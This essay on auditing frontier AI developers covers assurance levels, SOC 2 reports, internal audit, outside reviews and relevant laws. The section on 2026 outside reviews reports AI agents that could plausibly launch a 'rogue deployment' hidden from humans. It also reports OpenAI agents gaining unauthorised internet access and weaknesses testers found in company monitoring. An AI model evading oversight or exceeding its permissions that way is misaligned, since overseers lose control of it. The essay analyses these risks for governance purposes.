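Scope probably causes the most trouble at AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion that is right about the part an auditor examined but wrong about the company. It describes four ways this happens. An auditor may examine the best-behaved model while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company. The company may change a filter's threshold or give the model a new tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Or the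 company may protect its public product well but leave the servers that store its models exposed.

The wording of the conclusion also matters, because an auditor who hardly looked could truthfully write "We found no evidence of unauthorised access". Auditors in other fields distinguish limited assurance, in which they report that they noticed nothing wrong, from reasonable assurance, in which they have gathered enough evidence to state that something is right.

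### One date, several months, or a management system

Suppose the home insurer rents its language model from a vendor, which sends it three documents: a SOC 2 Type 1 report dated June 30, a SOC 2 Type 2 report for January to June, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants devised the SOC 2 report, for which an accountant examines a service provider's controls over security and, if the provider chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

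One of the vendor's controls is to cancel employees' access within a day of their leaving. In the Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether this control was suitably designed and in place on June 30, though the vendor could have introduced it only the day before. For the Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the control operated throughout the six months, and lists the tests and their results. The results might show that two of 25 former employees kept their access for a week.

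The accountant can still give a favourable overall opinion, for example because other controls limited what those two people could reach. The insurer should therefore read the list of exceptions as well as the opinion. It should also check whether the report leaves out the vendor's cloud provider, and which controls the accountant assumed customers would carry out. By December, the Type 2 report is five months out of date. If the vendor sends a letter stating that nothing has changed, that statement has not been independently verified.

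An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that a certification body has examined the vendor's system for managing AI and concluded that it conforms to the standard. Such certificates usually last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The certification body samples what the vendor does in practice, but the certificate lists no tests or deviations.

The Type 2 report is clearly the most useful of the three documents for evidence of how the controls operated. But none of them would show how often the model wrongly denies a claim, which is the insurer's main risk, so the insurer still has to test that itself.

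### An internal audit function for AI developers

The accord's internal team resembles an older proposal. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that developers of the most advanced models should have a team that judges their risk management and controls, is independent of senior managers and reports directly to the board. Schuett draws on the Three Lines Model, which is especially popular in finance. Under this model, the staff who provide a product manage its risks, specialists such as compliance officers support and challenge them, and internal auditors judge how well both groups are doing.

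Most directors work part-time and learn about risks from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear, so directors need their own auditors. For example, a chief risk officer might report that a new model poses little risk, and the head of internal audit could then tell the board that the method behind that rating is flawed.

Much of the internal auditors' work would concern the evaluations that developers use to decide whether a model is safe to release. Auditors could question how the company chooses which dangerous abilities to test for. They could try to predict later results from earlier ones, to learn how far the tests generalise. They could also sit in on discussions of the results, since people who want to release a model have a reason to play down bad ones. They would attend meetings and interview people, as well as read documents, to learn whether staff follow the company's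 safety framework or only appear to. Schuett also suggests that employees could report concerns about misconduct to the internal auditors.

Gomez and colleagues consider how a company could set up internal audit. They favour a permanent head of internal audit inside the company, who brings in outside specialists when needed. An entirely internal team can handle sensitive information safely, but outsiders may not trust its conclusions. Outsourcing looks more independent and is quick to arrange, but the company has to share sensitive information with a provider that knows it less well. Companies can change the arrangement later. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018 but had a largely in-house team by 2024.

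Auditors in most industries review high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues consider this a reasonable baseline for governance, such as who may approve a release, but too infrequent for controls that change quickly. They suggest more frequent audits after serious incidents, automated checks on systems such as access logs, and rapid reviews of new problems. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to half the average time between major model releases, so even it may finish after the model it covers has been released.

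The conclusions internal auditors can draw depend on the evidence they see. Organisation charts and policies show what a company intends. Procedures and system documents let auditors judge a control's design. To judge operating effectiveness, they need interviews, walkthroughs and incident records, plus logs and settings for technical controls. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017. An auditor who asked only for the policies would have found them in order, but the company left known security flaws unpatched until attackers used them.

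Schuett acknowledges several limits of internal audit. Internal auditors slow people down, and if they had found flaws in OpenAI's risk assessment of GPT-4, they might have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. Senior managers can find informal ways to influence them. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. The accord's team is particularly exposed to influence from senior managers, because the accord has no rule against managers choosing the team's members or setting its budget.

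Internal audit might not have prevented the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests either. Auditors plan their work around a list of the company's main risks, and Anthropic's own security programme had overlooked evaluations run by partners. Auditors who used the same list would have overlooked them too. They would have had to build their own list, for example by looking for every system that runs an unreleased model.

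### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for external audits, so that readers can tell how much checking supports a conclusion. The paper's cost figures are its own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Example of what the auditor could conclude | What could still be wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months. The auditor can query several versions of a model, switch some filters off and see a little internal information. | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. | Staff may not do what the documents describe, and the company may have systems it did not mention. | $300,000–600,000 |
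| 2: moderate | Months. The auditor sees parts of the models' internals, sample logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews staff. | The auditor reproduced the company's own evaluations, and staff followed the release rule for this model. | Problems may exist in areas the auditor did not sample, and the company may be hiding something. | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Years. The auditor has full access to all models and may examine anything. | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. | The company may have tampered with the auditor's monitoring or colluded with others. | Several million dollars a year |
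| 4: very high | Continuous. Several teams make unannounced inspections and use records that reveal tampering. | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat. | Someone may have invented a way to cheat that nobody anticipated. | Several million dollars a year |

Level 2 is the lowest level at which an auditor can judge operating effectiveness. At Level 1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely on trust and can find only glaring gaps between its policies and its documents. The Level 2 example covers only one release, so to conclude that staff followed the release rule all year, the auditor would need a list of every release and enough of the supporting records.

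In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only Level 1 could be achieved immediately. They expected Level 2 to be ready by mid-2026, Level 3 possibly in early 2027 and Level 4 possibly in late 2027, given enough investment. They recommended Level 1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Independence requirements get stricter at higher assurance levels. Level 1 auditors must disclose conflicts of interest. At Level 2, they must also observe waiting periods when moving between audit firms and AI companies, and may not depend too heavily on one client. At Level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay them. If the accord's signatories pay their auditors directly, those auditors cannot give Level 3 assurance, regardless of how much access they have.

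A level describes an auditor's access and effort but does not guarantee skill. An incompetent auditor with full access could produce a Level 3 report that deserves less trust than a good Level 1 report. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a programme to accredit auditors, and a body modelled on the PCAOB that can withdraw accreditation. They also want findings to expire automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true. For example, a report on a model's filters might lapse when the company replaces them.

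### What outside reviewers saw and found in 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was the broadest outside assessment of the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies monitored AI use. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

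METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. The four companies' safeguards therefore could not rule out an attempt. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months, and the unauthorised internet access by OpenAI's agents in May suggests the warning was reasonable.

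The companies could not block the report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any of them could have left without explanation before approving the use of its private information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had taken part and left. The companies could also redact their private information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. Readers can therefore rely more on the criticisms in the report than on the absence of criticism.

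Outside testers also found faults in short tests of particular safeguards. METR's *Updates* page records that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. In a similar three-week test at OpenAI, an employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in the monitoring. The sample is small, but both times the testers found problems that the company's own staff had missed.

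METR also reviewed several of Anthropic's published arguments that the risk from its models is low. In March, METR (2026) used some non-public evidence to examine the argument about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it considered several of the supporting claims weak.

The review in May shows why it is worth reading past the conclusion. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development, but its most useful finding was that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's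 release, including METR's own tests.

Two reviews from the autumn were done on very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could judge its reasoning but not check whether the safeguards it described were running. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

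Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters because a threshold gives a warning only if the company notices when a model crosses it.

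Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate the four break-ins during its hacking tests. Anthropic says the terms include access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. Anthropic had already found the fourth incident while preparing records for METR, so having to hand over complete records can expose what a company's own search missed.

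Wider access also makes auditors more attractive to attackers. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors handle the most sensitive material on a company's premises or on devices the company monitors, though the company must not be able to watch or influence their tests.

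### Whether audits find failures

The best evidence on how far auditors' opinions can be relied on comes from financial auditing, because the PCAOB inspects the auditors and publishes the results. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, the PCAOB found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That share fell to 39% in 2024, and at the four largest firms it fell from 26% to 20%.

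The PCAOB picks many of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so these figures overstate the problem for audits in general. An unsupported opinion can also be correct. But financial auditors still often sign opinions without enough evidence, even though they have licences, detailed standards and an inspector who can fine them. Auditors of AI controls have much less regulation and guidance, so they will probably do worse at first, though nobody can measure how much worse until someone inspects their work.

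Studies that Schuett cites link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This may be partly because companies that already care about their controls are more likely to pay for internal auditors.

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires annual bias audits of the automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must test the tools, and employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that the tools will be used. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints.

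The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of that enforcement in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, and 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's auditors made to the city's helpline about such tools did not reach the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

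Waiting for complaints was a weak design because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain, and an employer that ignores the law may never tell them. A binding rule that nobody checks can leave companies nearly as free as a voluntary one, so the New York result also weakens the simplest argument against the White House accord, that binding rules would solve its problems. Legislators who want to turn the accord into law would need to pay for inspectors who choose which companies to inspect.

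### Whether audits reward paperwork

Critics of auditing argue that it teaches companies to produce documents. An auditor asks for evidence that staff reviewed a model's output, so the company creates a review form and staff learn to complete it. The company with the best files may not be the safest. Schuett, drawing on research on auditing, raises the related worry that an organisation can care more about being seen to have an audit than about what the auditor finds. Producing the documents also takes up the time of people who could be repairing controls.

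The objection is valid for audits that rely on policies and forms, such as the outside review of procedures that SaferAI found in Anthropic's framework.

Defenders can answer that auditors don't have to accept documents as evidence. Auditors can plant a violation and see whether anyone responds, try to reach the internet from inside a sandbox, or decide a sample of claims without seeing the model's drafts. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and to keep companies from preparing for the tests. METR's three-week tests of monitoring worked roughly this way, so good documentation would not have helped either company.

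The reply is strong for safeguards, which an auditor can test directly, but weaker for decisions. An auditor cannot rerun the meeting where a board committee approved a release, and has to rely on minutes and interviews, which people can shape to look good. Part of the critics' complaint will therefore remain true for these controls, however skilled the auditor is.

### What the law requires

California and New York have laws on the most advanced models, but as enacted neither requires an outside audit. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework that describes their approach to using outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the measures taken to reduce those risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can apparently comply by saying so. New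 York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Brundage and colleagues find that the two laws cover information security fully, misuse and unintended behaviour partly, and social harms such as addiction to AI not at all.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary, goes further. Gomez and colleagues explain that its eighth commitment requires a company to make someone responsible for assessing how well it manages systemic risks, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can give this job to employees or outsiders. This arrangement is similar to the accord's internal team and board committee, but the code gives no fixed role to an outside auditor of controls.

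The code calls for qualified outside evaluators to test the riskiest models, in addition to the company's own tests. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched and found no qualified evaluator. These evaluators mainly test what a model can do and how well its safeguards resist attack, so they could approve a model without learning whether the company's monitors had run all year. The exception for a failed search is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help train more of them. Six large developers are now trying to find auditors before the end of December.
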